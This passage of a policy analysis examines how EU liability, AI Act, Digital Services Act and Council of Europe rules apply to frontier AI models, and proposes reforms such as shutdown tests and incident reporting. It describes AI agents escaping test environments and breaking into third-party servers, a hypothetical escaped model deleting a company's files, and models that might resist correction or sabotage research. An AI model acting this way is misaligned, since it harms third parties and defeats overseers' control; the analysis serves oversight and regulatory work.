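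Few people could find a defect inside a frontier model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Once a claim is plausible, the company must disclose relevant evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court also presumes a defect if the product does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctions in ordinary use. If proof is still excessively difficult because the technology is complex, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

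*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises providers to assume that courts will treat a breach of the AI Act's essential requirements as strong evidence of a defect. The Act could therefore influence companies through private lawsuits as well as the AI Office. But the AI Omnibus postponed this effect for high-risk systems, because until December 2027 a victim cannot argue that a missing log or stop button breaches the Act.

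The manufacturer has several defences. It is not liable if it proves any of the following:

- it did not place the product on the market or put it into service;
- the defect probably arose later, unless it came from software or updates that the manufacturer still controls;
- the defect resulted from complying with legal requirements;
- nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge.

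Courts judge the last defence by the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, regardless of what the company knew. After the break-ins of 2026, a developer would struggle to argue that nobody could have known agents might leave a test environment. It might still argue that nobody could have discovered a particular flaw in its model. Member states can remove this defence for specific types of product.

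Products already on the market by 9 December stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product. A later upgrade that substantially changes such a product can bring it under the new rules.

### A model that escapes from a test

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model in California in March 2027. The model leaves its test environment, enters the servers of a small web-hosting company in Ghent and deletes files, and the company has to close for a week. The table shows which losses the directive covers.

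| Victim and loss | Covered? |
|---|---|
| The hosting company's repairs and lost income | No, because only natural persons have a right to compensation |
| A freelancer's files, used for both work and private life | No, because any professional use excludes the data |
| A family's photographs | In principle, including the cost of restoring them, but not if the family has a free backup |
| Private messages that the model read but did not delete | No, because a breach of privacy alone is not enough, though data protection law may help |
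| A customer's medically recognised psychological illness | In principle |

The company with the largest loss therefore has no claim under the directive. The gap also affects customers who use an agent voluntarily. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an agent under its own brand is strictly liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

Even the family would probably fail. The developer never placed the model on the market, and it used the model only in California, so it didn't put the model into service in the EU either. The family could reply that the model was active on a server in Ghent, but nobody there was using it.

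The family would have a better case if the developer had run the test in Paris. The directive treats a company that develops a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it counts an unreleased product as put into service once somebody first uses it commercially in the EU. Unlike the AI Act, it doesn't require that use to match an intended purpose, and it has no general exclusion for research and testing. A coding agent that staff in Paris use every day fits this definition well. A security test fits less clearly, and no court has yet interpreted the new text. The directive may cover some internal models that aren't subject to the Act's duties for models, provided the company uses them in the EU.

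Gianmarco Gori, the legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that its product left its control against its will. He asked whether it is enough for an AI company to say it didn't want this to happen, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent it. The directive's recital on this point describes a product removed by another person, such as a thief, so it is doubtful that the argument covers a model that breaks out by itself. But the developer in California doesn't need this argument, because it can rely on never having released the model. This has the perverse result that a careless developer can avoid strict liability for an unreleased model, while a careful one remains liable for a defective model that it sells.

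### What the AI Liability Directive would have added

The hosting company would have to sue for negligence under national law, which the Product Liability Directive leaves intact. The company would have to prove that the developer was careless, for example by leaving the test environment connected to the internet, and that this caused the break-in. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's logs. If the developer had publicly admitted the incident, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, causation would be much easier to prove.

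The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022), a proposal that never became law, dealt with negligence claims of this kind. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main tools, a power for courts to order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and a rebuttable presumption of causality. If a victim showed that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could have presumed that the breach caused the AI system's behaviour. Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* notes that businesses could also have used the rules. The scope article, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, covered damage caused by an AI system and did not require the system to be on the market.

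The proposal would still have given the hosting company less help than it needed. The power to order disclosure applied only to high-risk systems, and a model in a cybersecurity test would seldom be one. For other systems, the presumption of causality applied only when proof was excessively difficult, and Verfassungsblog (2025) criticises thresholds like this one as vague. The company would first have had to prove carelessness, its hardest task, and for that it needed the developer's logs. A 2024 study for Parliament recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI, which might have solved this problem.

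The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, citing "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025). The withdrawal became official that October. Commissioner Jozef Síkela later blamed reluctance among national governments, but Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee had called the directive premature and unnecessary. In December 2025 Parliament's legal affairs committee decided not to challenge the withdrawal in court, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action* (2025). The break-ins revived the argument, and Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) reports a call for a new law covering testing and development.

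National courts may partly fill the gap. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) cites a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that a ban on circumstantial evidence would undermine product liability law, and suggests that courts may apply similar reasoning to complex AI cases. Courts could also use the old presumption that some accidents do not normally happen without negligence. A judge could infer negligence from a model's escape to a third party's server, because this would not normally happen if the developer had sealed the test environment properly. But victims could not count on 27 national legal systems to reach the same result.

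Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that several members of Parliament worry that neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large companies' experiments cause harm. Under current law they are right, especially about businesses. These gaps also weaken prevention, because liability for damages can make a developer seal its test environment more carefully, but only against losses it expects to pay for. Since no company can pay more than it owns, this incentive is weakest for the worst accidents.

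### Computer crime and product security

European law already treats hacking as a crime, whatever tools the hacker uses. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* explains that legislators left most AI-enabled cyberattacks to existing laws so that the AI Act would not duplicate them. These laws cover a criminal who orders an AI agent to attack a bank, because the criminal intends the attack. It makes no legal difference whether the developer has released the agent.

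Criminal law is a poor safeguard against carelessness that lets a model escape from a test and break into someone else's servers. A 2013 EU directive requires member states to punish intentional, unauthorised access to computer systems. However, a court cannot convict a model, and the engineers did not intend the break-in. The directive can make a company liable if poor supervision lets a person under its authority commit the crime for its benefit, but here no person has committed it. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff watched the break-in happen and let the model continue.

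Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices, start in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to design products to resist attack, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. The Act should make the hosting company's software harder to break into and agents on sale harder for criminals to hijack. But its standards address attacks on the product, so an agent could meet them and still attack someone else. The Act also covers only products on the market, so it adds no duties for an unreleased model.

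### Large chatbots under the Digital Services Act

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which places its heaviest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. It must assess and reduce risks such as harm to minors, users' mental well-being and elections.

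These duties are preventive, and some go further than the AI Act's. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that OpenAI will face independent audits and that approved researchers can request data to study systemic risks. Under the AI Act, outsiders see little more than summaries of a company's safety documents. Researchers could use the DSA to study how a chatbot influences what millions of people read, which concerns society's control over AI more than a developer's control over its model.

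It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but many conversations involve no search. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function may count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, and that the DSA lets regulators examine the underlying model's design either way. They leave open whether the Commission will designate the chat function.

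The Digital Services Act does little to regulate the most dangerous models because its threshold depends on the number of users. A model that only a company's own staff use cannot meet that threshold, even if it is far more capable than a popular chatbot that does.

### The Council of Europe's Convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Eunews (2024) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on AI and democratic principles. The Convention requires states to ensure oversight suited to the context and the risks, to assess and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to give people remedies. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses that are incompatible with those values. The Convention doesn't set a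 capability threshold or require developers to be able to shut down their models.

States must apply the Convention to their own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, each state can either apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly or take "other appropriate measures". Ukraine chose other measures. The EU declared that it would apply the obligations to private companies through the AI Act, according to the Dutch government's treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Overheid.nl). The declaration mentions that other EU laws may also contribute. Applying the obligations directly is the stricter choice on paper, but in practice it adds little for frontier models, because a model that the AI Act doesn't cover is still outside the law the EU chose for applying them.

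The Convention is more helpful on testing. It excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which an agent might get into a hospital's patient records would plausibly meet that condition. Critics could therefore argue that the EU must regulate such tests more clearly to comply with the Convention, but a victim could not sue a developer on that basis.

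The Council of Europe (2026) reports that the EU ratified the Convention on 15 May 2026. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The treaty takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member, so its ratification doesn't count towards those three. A Council of Europe leaflet published after the EU ratified lists 21 signatories, including all G7 members, but no other ratification.

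### Military and national security uses

Both the AI Act and the Convention leave out the uses of AI in which a loss of control could be deadliest.

| Activity | AI Act | Convention |
|---|---|---|
| National defence | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | Outside the scope altogether |
| National security | Excludes systems used exclusively for this purpose | States need not apply it, but must respect international law and democratic institutions |
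| Civilian research and testing before release | Excluded, apart from real-world testing | Excluded, unless testing could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The AI Act excludes military and national security systems because the EU treaties make national security the sole responsibility of member states. The exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so a private company's targeting software falls outside the Act if only armed forces use it. The Elcano Royal Institute notes that dual-use systems, which have both military and civilian purposes, remain covered.

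The Act's specific exclusion for defence mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. Suppose a company sells a frontier model to the public in Europe and also builds a targeting system on it for a defence ministry. The company keeps all its duties for the model, including the duty to assess the risk of loss of control. The targeting system is exempt, so the Act doesn't require anyone to be able to stop it. The ministry may also keep secret which tools and permissions it has given the model, and the company's assessment would then leave out some of the most dangerous conditions of use.

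The Act would probably impose no duties for a model that a state builds for itself or commissions solely for an intelligence service. This could matter more as capabilities grow. If governments decided that the strongest models were too dangerous to sell and reserved them for defence, the Act's safety duties would apply only to weaker ones. The AI Office would have no right to test the reserved models or to learn of accidents involving them.

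Some other law would still apply to these models. The law of armed conflict covers attacks that use AI, and national parliaments and courts can supervise armed forces and intelligence services to varying degrees. An army also has its own reasons to want weapons it can control. But it gains an advantage by delegating to AI decisions that people would make too slowly, and neither the AI Act nor the Convention limits how much it can delegate.

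## Instruments that could close the gaps

In September 2026, journalists in Brussels asked the European Commission about a call from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development. A spokesperson replied that the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports the view of Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute that Brussels still has no "clear red lines" and no independent testing of the strongest systems, and has not said convincingly how it would respond if nobody could show that a system was under meaningful human control. Hamish Hobbs, who directs AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told Soares that the summer's break-ins showed current safeguards were "entirely inadequate".

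The spokesperson was mostly right about models on sale in Europe, but much less so about models that are never released. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced further steps the same week. How soon the EU could close the remaining gaps depends largely on the kind of legal act each one requires.

### What the Commission can do under the present Act

The quickest repair would be new guidelines that say when testing ends and internal use begins. Meyers and colleagues want the AI Office to issue guidance on systems built on general-purpose models, though they would have regulators first watch how well contracts and market incentives contain the risks. For internal use, the Commission could offer a rule of thumb, as it did for deciding which models are general-purpose. It might treat a model with systemic risk as in use once 100 employees have worked with it for 30 days, or once it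 changes code that serves customers. (The numbers are invented.)

Such guidelines would take little effort to produce and would remove much of the doubt about coding agents that staff in the EU use every day. But they can only interpret the Act, so they could not remove its exclusion for models still in research. Companies could also challenge the interpretation in court, or avoid coverage by limiting a trial to 99 employees.

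A revised Code of Practice could deal with what companies do during testing. The most obvious addition is a duty to report every escape from a test environment, including those that hurt nobody. For prevention, Stix and colleagues suggest that a developer examine three things before giving an AI system a job. A company whose agent maintains its training code could apply them like this:

- Deployment context: AI research is a high-stakes setting, so the company works out what else would fail if the agent damaged the code.
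- Affordances, meaning what the surroundings let the agent do: the agent needs some public software packages, so the company gives it a local copy of them and no internet connection.
- Permissions: the agent may propose changes but not approve them.

Stix and colleagues also want developers to prepare for future models that persuade staff to grant them more access, and to have emergency plans that people can carry out easily. The second item on the list is directly relevant to the break-ins, since OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet. Agents with fewer permissions would work more slowly, because they would have to wait for people more often. The Code is also voluntary. Meta has already refused to sign it, and every stricter measure gives other companies a reason to leave.

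The Code doesn't help with incidents involving smaller models. Meyers and colleagues point out that providers of models without systemic risk have no duty to monitor them after release, or to share information about serious incidents with the firms that build on them. If one customer's agent deletes files because of a flaw in such a model, the other customers may never hear of it. They propose that industry set up a shared system for incident reports, with a common format and protection for trade secrets. This would help companies that want to learn from one another, but a company with embarrassing incidents has the least reason to join. OpenAI took four months to confirm what its agents had done at RubyGems.

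More staff would make all of these rules more credible, and Brando Benifei and the think tank Pour Demain have both called for this. Going from July's 36 model evaluators to the 160 supervisors that Pour Demain recommends would cost about €25 million a year, at a generous guess of €200,000 per additional person. Von der Leyen expects around €30 billion for seven "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for advanced models, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Recruiting enough qualified people will be harder than funding the posts.

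Working with other countries could bring in expertise sooner than hiring. Von der Leyen said in her speech that she wanted to work with Canada, the United Kingdom and others on model evaluation, verification, early warning and security. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, so the AI Office could learn its methods, though the institute may not be free to share what companies have told it in confidence. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, told Soares and Jahangir that Europe needs enough technical expertise of its own in models and hardware, because frontier expertise builds on itself across capabilities, talent and the ability to evaluate systems.

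### New thresholds by delegated act

Meyers and colleagues ask the AI Office to reconsider its use of compute thresholds. The Commission can change these thresholds by delegated act, but deciding what to measure instead is harder.

One candidate is an index that combines many benchmarks into a single score. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index to limit how fast models improve, ideally with private benchmarks added so that developers cannot train for the test. The EU could instead use such an index to decide which models carry the extra duties. If the best model scored 160 and the threshold were 150, a model that scored 155 would carry those duties even if its training compute was below 10^25 FLOP.

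A score has the serious disadvantage that nobody can measure it until the model exists, whereas a developer can calculate compute before training starts. The Commission should therefore keep compute as the early trigger and add the index as a second way for models to qualify for the class. It would also have to decide whether the index threshold should rise with the best model's score. A rising threshold would exclude older models that are still dangerous, while a fixed one would eventually cover almost every model on sale.

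Small developers would bear most of the cost, because they would have to pay for tests to show that their models were below the threshold. The AI Office could run the tests itself, but it would need the staff. Even a perfect index would change only which models belong to the class. It could not extend the duties to a model that has never entered the market, because a delegated act cannot change the Act's scope.

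### Writing internal models into the Act

Legislators would have to amend the Act to put its coverage of unreleased models beyond doubt. They can do so fairly quickly. The AI Omnibus, which amended the Act, entered into force just over eight months after the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025. However, that amendment mainly gave companies more time, and an August 2026 deadline put pressure on all sides to agree. A proposal to add duties would meet more resistance.

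The obvious amendment would make the duties on models with systemic risk apply once such a model is used internally. Kwon and Casper offer a usable definition, under which a system is internally deployed when it is available only within the company that developed it and is functioning, performing tasks and generating value there. This definition would cover a coding agent that staff use daily, but it would miss most of the break-ins of 2026, because a model in a cybersecurity test is not yet doing useful work.

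Amodei's proposal would impose duties earlier. According to Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, a company would have to assess the risks each time it began training a new frontier model or deployed one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators. The proposal is for American legislation, but the EU could apply duties at the same points. This would put what the Commission already says about duties during pre-training into the AI Act's articles, making the Commission's position much easier to defend in court.

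The amendment would also have to reach models outside the EU, since most frontier developers train and test theirs in the United States. One solution is to attach the duties to the company. Any provider that sells a model with systemic risk in the EU would then have to meet the duties for all its models above the threshold, wherever it keeps them. This would cover OpenAI's tests in California and miss only developers that sell nothing in Europe. The US government would probably object that the EU was regulating American laboratories, and a company might give up the European market to avoid the duties.

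### What the American state laws show about reporting

Requiring developers to report on internal models would address a simpler problem, that officials may not know the models exist. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already impose this duty. Kwon and Casper report that both laws require companies to provide quarterly summaries of internal use and review their own safety frameworks every year. Developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Only the California law protects whistleblowers.

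The two laws also have weaknesses that an EU version should avoid. Neither defines "extensive" use, specifies which changes to a system would require an update before the next quarter, or provides for independent verification. SB 53 was already in force when agents from OpenAI, a Californian company, broke into Hugging Face, so the law's reports did not prevent the break-in.

An EU version could be based on facts instead of summaries. Each quarter, a developer might list every unreleased model above the compute threshold, what tools and permissions it has, how many copies run at once, and how much of the company's research it does. It could also report how fast its models are improving, which would reveal the kind of acceleration METR found at Anthropic. A well-run company should already have these figures, so the report would take little work to produce. It would be of little use if nobody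 read it critically or checked whether the list was complete. Whistleblower protection would help, because an engineer is likely to know about a model the company left out.

### Making outside evaluation compulsory

Amodei's second principle is mandatory testing of frontier models by government agencies or government-licensed organisations for risks including biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* adds that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and enough access to models. In the EU, an amendment to Article 55 could require outside evaluation of every model with systemic risk, including those whose providers have not signed the Code. It could also remove the exception for companies that cannot find an evaluator.

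This might not improve anything if the company chooses and pays the evaluator, who would then have a reason to be lenient. The AI Office could instead collect a fee from each provider and assign an evaluator from an approved list. It could base that list on the system for scoring evaluators that it presented in July. Because there are still few qualified evaluators, a strict requirement might delay releases for months. Loosening it might let firms onto the list whose evaluations add little.

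Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised and acted on the results, while an evaluator finds out what the model can do. The EU needs both, because the break-ins came largely from faults in how companies set up their tests, which an evaluation of the finished model might never reveal. There is no evidence yet on how well the Illinois audits work. Yearly audits could also be too slow for this industry, because a company may replace its model twice between audits.

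### A duty to keep models correctable and able to be shut down

The Act has no general rule that a developer must be able to stop and correct its own model. Uuk's question about a system that nobody can show to be under control is relevant to this gap, but doesn't include a proposal for a particular duty. An amendment could require developers to keep a list of every copy of a model they run, maintain a way to stop them all that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, and test that method regularly.

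A shutdown test might work as follows. A developer believes it is running 200,000 copies of its agent in five data centres. Without warning the teams that use the agent, it orders a full stop in one centre, where 40,000 copies should be running. After ten minutes, 39,900 have stopped. The other 100 are running under an account that an engineer created for an experiment and forgot, and the central switch doesn't cover that account. The company fixes this and repeats the test elsewhere. An inspector can check each of these steps without settling any dispute about the model's goals.

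Correctability is harder to test. The developer could choose a habit, such as skipping failed tests, and train the model to drop it. Outsiders could then check over several weeks whether the habit returns when the model has no sign that anyone is watching. A pass would show only that the developer corrected this habit. The model might still resist a change that conflicted more with its goals, so the law should treat the result as evidence of correctability but not as certification.

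Stopping a data centre to test the shutdown switch interrupts paying customers, though the company could move their work elsewhere first. A bigger limitation is that the testing duty cannot cover copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. A test would also show only that the switch works, not that anyone would use it if doing so cost the company a billion euros. The law should therefore set the consequences of a failed test in advance, such as barring the model from AI research until it passes.

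Stix and colleagues argue that the duty would still be needed even if researchers solved the alignment problem and could build models with reliable goals. Ordinary malfunctions could still cause a loss of control, they say, and society would have to maintain its defences permanently.

### Power to stop a model

Under the Code, officials receive a company's safety case when the model goes on sale, and sometimes later. Amodei would let the government block commercial releases and internal training or deployment if the risk to the public is unacceptable, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. This goes further than Anthropic's earlier policy framework. The framework would let the government "block or deter" deployment of models with a significant risk of catastrophic harm, but it also warned against overly broad powers.

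In Europe, this would take a new law or a very large amendment. It could resemble EU merger control, which requires companies to notify large mergers and wait for clearance before completing them. A developer would submit its evidence before a training run or release, and the AI Office would have a fixed number of weeks to object. Officials, rather than the company, would make the final decision on how much risk is acceptable. Legislators would still have to define that level of risk, because otherwise the office would be making the same judgement as the company with less information. An understaffed office might also approve everything by default, which would be worse than having no approval requirement, because the company could cite its official clearance after an accident.

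Evaluators who work inside companies would give officials better information for such decisions. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes evaluators with continuing access similar to that of employees. They verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place in banks. Kwon and Casper mention another precedent, the American nuclear regulator, whose inspectors work on site and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

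In September, Anthropic committed to embedded outside evaluators, and it has begun working with them, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A voluntary arrangement shows that a company can admit outsiders and keep operating. But the company can end it, and the evaluators may grow too friendly with the people they watch. A law could fix both problems by letting the regulator choose the evaluators and requiring that they rotate. The AI Office could achieve some of this sooner if OpenAI or Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators as a binding commitment, which the Act already allows.

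### Liability with compulsory insurance

None of Amodei's five principles deals with compensation. A new EU law could make developers strictly liable for harm their models cause during testing, including losses to businesses, and require them to carry insurance, as EU law already requires for cars. The hosting company in Ghent from the earlier example could then claim for its lost week without proving negligence. Insurers would have a reason to inspect test environments, and developers with poor containment would pay higher premiums.

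The premiums would burden small developers most. Insurers also have little data for pricing them, so they might exclude the events that matter most. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months of September 2026, a swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No insurer could pay that much. Compulsory insurance would work well for break-ins like the one at RubyGems, but the EU would need to cap the cover and decide who pays for damage above the cap.

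### Proposals to pace development

In September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was advancing much faster because it had begun to help build its successors, and in the Hugging Face incident agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. Amodei proposed three steps: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments to the extent that each side can verify the other's compliance. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders enough time to confirm that they have done so.

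The November essay proposes principles for legislation based on part of this. One is a "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. For example, Amodei suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. Another principle would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before letting it do research on improving future models, and has postponed training its next model from November to January.

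The AI Futures Project would go much further and let companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. The effect of these waiting periods depends on how often a company produces a new model. If it finishes one every three months, a 14-day wait still leaves about 11 weeks in which the newest model can help build the next. With a 90-day wait, the newest model starts work at about the time its successor is ready. With a nine-month wait, the company has to use a model three generations old for the research. This longer wait also delays the point at which an AI system is capable enough to sabotage the work or pass its own goals to its successor, and gives people more time to discover that it can.

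All of these rules would be difficult to apply because engineers use coding agents for almost everything, and an improvement to a general software library may also speed up training. Someone would have to decide which work counts as research on future models and check the logs. The wait would also delay progress by less than its full length, because an old model can become more useful with better tools or more computation per task.

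In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that competition makes serious harm more likely but objects to letting the industry police itself. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason to distrust a pace set by the leading company, since a slower race could protect its lead, but a weaker objection to the November proposals, which would bind Anthropic by law. In those proposals, Amodei argues that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk.

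In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies made a similar appeal, asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP assessed the appeal and found empirical evidence of rapid progress towards automation, but said it is less well understood how much this will speed up AI or what risks it poses. IFP still considers some preparation warranted, a more modest step than imposing a limit now.

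Von der Leyen took up the phrase within days of Amodei's first essay. According to The News International's *EU steps up AI safety push with frontier labs talks* (2026), she told the European Parliament she would invite the main developers to discuss "how we can support ongoing industry efforts to pace the frontier". She did not propose a limit or a law. Cori Crider, director of the Future of Tech Institute, complained that the speech copied Amodei's rhetoric almost wholesale.

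The invitation could still be useful because the Commission could explain which safety agreements between the companies it would accept. The EU treaties prohibit agreements between competitors that limit technical development, unless an exemption applies, and the Commission enforces that prohibition. It would have to guard against companies using the talks to divide up the market.

### What the EU could do alone

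Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that members of the European Parliament gave von der Leyen's speech a mixed reception, and that sceptics pointed out most leading developers are based outside Europe. The EU cannot send an inspector to Texas or stop a training run there, but it controls access to its market, which is worth a lot to companies that need customers to pay for their computing.

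The EU could make a waiting period a condition of sale. A provider would have to show, with logs and testimony from embedded evaluators, that it had not used any model younger than, say, 90 days to develop the one it wants to sell in Europe. This would let the EU influence how an American company works without claiming authority over its laboratories. It would not restrict the development of a model that the company never intends to sell in Europe, and a provider might find it easier to offer Europeans an older model. If only Europe imposed the condition, the most likely result would be later releases in Europe and little change in the pace of development elsewhere.

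If the EU acts alone, requiring disclosure is better than limiting the pace of development. A company can describe its internal models to the AI Office without slowing down, so it has less reason to leave, and what officials learn about a risk in California is useful in every country. Limits on pace make more sense if the EU imposes them jointly with the United States. Amodei's third step would eventually need China as well. The United States and China have set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which is a beginning, but they are far from letting each other inspect data centres.

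Political signals from Europe are cautious. National leaders held the EU's first AI summit in Dublin on 13 November. The agenda put competitiveness first, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit*, although Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate known for warnings about AI, was there to brief the leaders. The leaders called for more investment. António Costa, who chairs their meetings, stressed supervision and international cooperation, and said the EU would return to the subject in February 2027.

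If the leaders asked for legislation then, the amendments could hardly apply before 2028. The Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force, and it was another two years before the Commission could enforce the duties on models. The times in the table are estimates based on that timeline, counted from a decision to begin.

| Gap | Instrument | Legal route | Likely time |
|---|---|---|---|
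| Nobody agrees when testing ends and internal use begins | Guidelines with a rule of thumb | Commission decision | About 6 months |
| Companies need not report every escape from a test | Duty to report all escapes | Binding commitments, then a revised Code | Months for commitments; about a year for the Code |
| The AI Office has too few experts | More staff and shared testing with partner countries | Budget and cooperation agreements | 1 to 2 years |
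| Small, efficient models stay below the compute line | Capability index alongside compute | Delegated act | About a year |
| Unreleased models may fall outside the Act, unseen by officials | Duties from the start of training, with quarterly reports | Amendment | 1 to 3 years |
| Some companies can avoid outside evaluation | Evaluators whom the AI Office approves and assigns | Amendment | 1 to 3 years, longer if evaluators are scarce |
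| Developers need not keep models correctable and able to be shut down | Regular tests of shutdown and correction | Amendment | 1 to 3 years |
| Companies decide how much risk is acceptable | Official power to block training or release | New law or major amendment | 3 years or more |
| Businesses that a model harms may get no compensation | Strict liability with compulsory insurance | New law | 3 years or more |
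| AI research may speed up faster than oversight can follow | Waiting periods and limits on pace | New law in the EU; treaty for a global limit | 3 years or more for a law; unpredictable for a treaty |

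## Whether regulating now is premature

People who call European rules for frontier models premature make at least five arguments. They want legislators to wait for better evidence, settled definitions, cheaper compliance, a European AI industry or stronger institutions. These arguments need separate answers, partly because some concern the duties on frontier models and others mainly concern the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring tools.

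### Evidence that people could lose control

The best-known case for doubting that people will lose control of AI is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and reject the view that it is akin to a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. If they are right, the duty to assess loss of control makes companies prepare for an event nobody has seen. Companies could only guess at its probability, and officials might act on those guesses while neglecting ordinary harms. President Trump has gone further and called existential risk from AI a "hoax", according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

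The sceptics also have a good point about measurement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) note in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that most tests of whether AI can automate AI research use tasks with easily verified results. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had frontier agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, but its estimate concerns well-defined tasks, so it doesn't settle this dispute.

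In the break-ins of 2026, agents escaped from environments built to contain them, which refutes the claim that there is no evidence at all. But nobody has seen an AI system that its developer could not eventually shut down. The evidence for a permanent loss of control is still indirect, because it comes from extrapolating current trends and from tests that models may recognise as tests.

How much evidence of danger is needed to justify a rule depends on what the rule requires. A rule that makes companies test their models and report the results needs little, especially since the tests would produce better evidence. A law that stopped training runs would need much more.

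### What EU law requires before regulators act

EU law takes a similar approach. Under the precautionary principle, authorities may act against a serious risk before scientists know for certain whether it exists or how large it is. The EU treaties mention the principle only for environmental policy, but the EU's courts also apply it to public health. In the *Pfizer* judgment of 2002, they upheld a ban on feeding farm animals a growth-promoting antibiotic, although nobody had proved that this would spread antibiotic resistance to people. They also held that authorities may not act on a purely hypothetical risk and must first assess the available science as thoroughly as they can. The Code of Practice refers to the principle in its recitals, for systemic risks that can't yet be fully assessed with existing data.

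A precautionary measure must also be proportionate. Courts ask whether it can achieve its aim, whether a less burdensome measure would work as well, and whether the burden is out of proportion to the benefit. A duty to report every escape from a test environment would pass easily, because reporting takes little effort and officials have no other dependable way to learn of escapes. A ban on training any model above 10^26 FLOP would probably fail on the second question unless its supporters could show that testing and containment were not enough. Under Commission guidance from 2000, authorities should also review precautionary measures as new data arrive. Thin evidence therefore supports mild, provisional rules more than it supports having no rules.

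The principle doesn't automatically favour regulation, because rules can also cause harm. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers. A regulator that looked only at crashes involving those cars would miss the lives they could save.

### Definitions and tests that may not last

Kristina Khutsishvili makes the best case that the law has fixed its concepts too early. The term "general-purpose AI" appeared rarely, if at all, in research before the Act, Khutsishvili writes, so legislators gave legal force to a category that may never have been coherent. In a talk at Cambridge, the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the term for something that doesn't exist yet, a model that could quickly learn to do well in any task environment. A bureaucracy needs fixed categories to function, which is a problem when researchers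 in a young science keep replacing theirs. Khutsishvili fears the result is a framework that is hard to revise.

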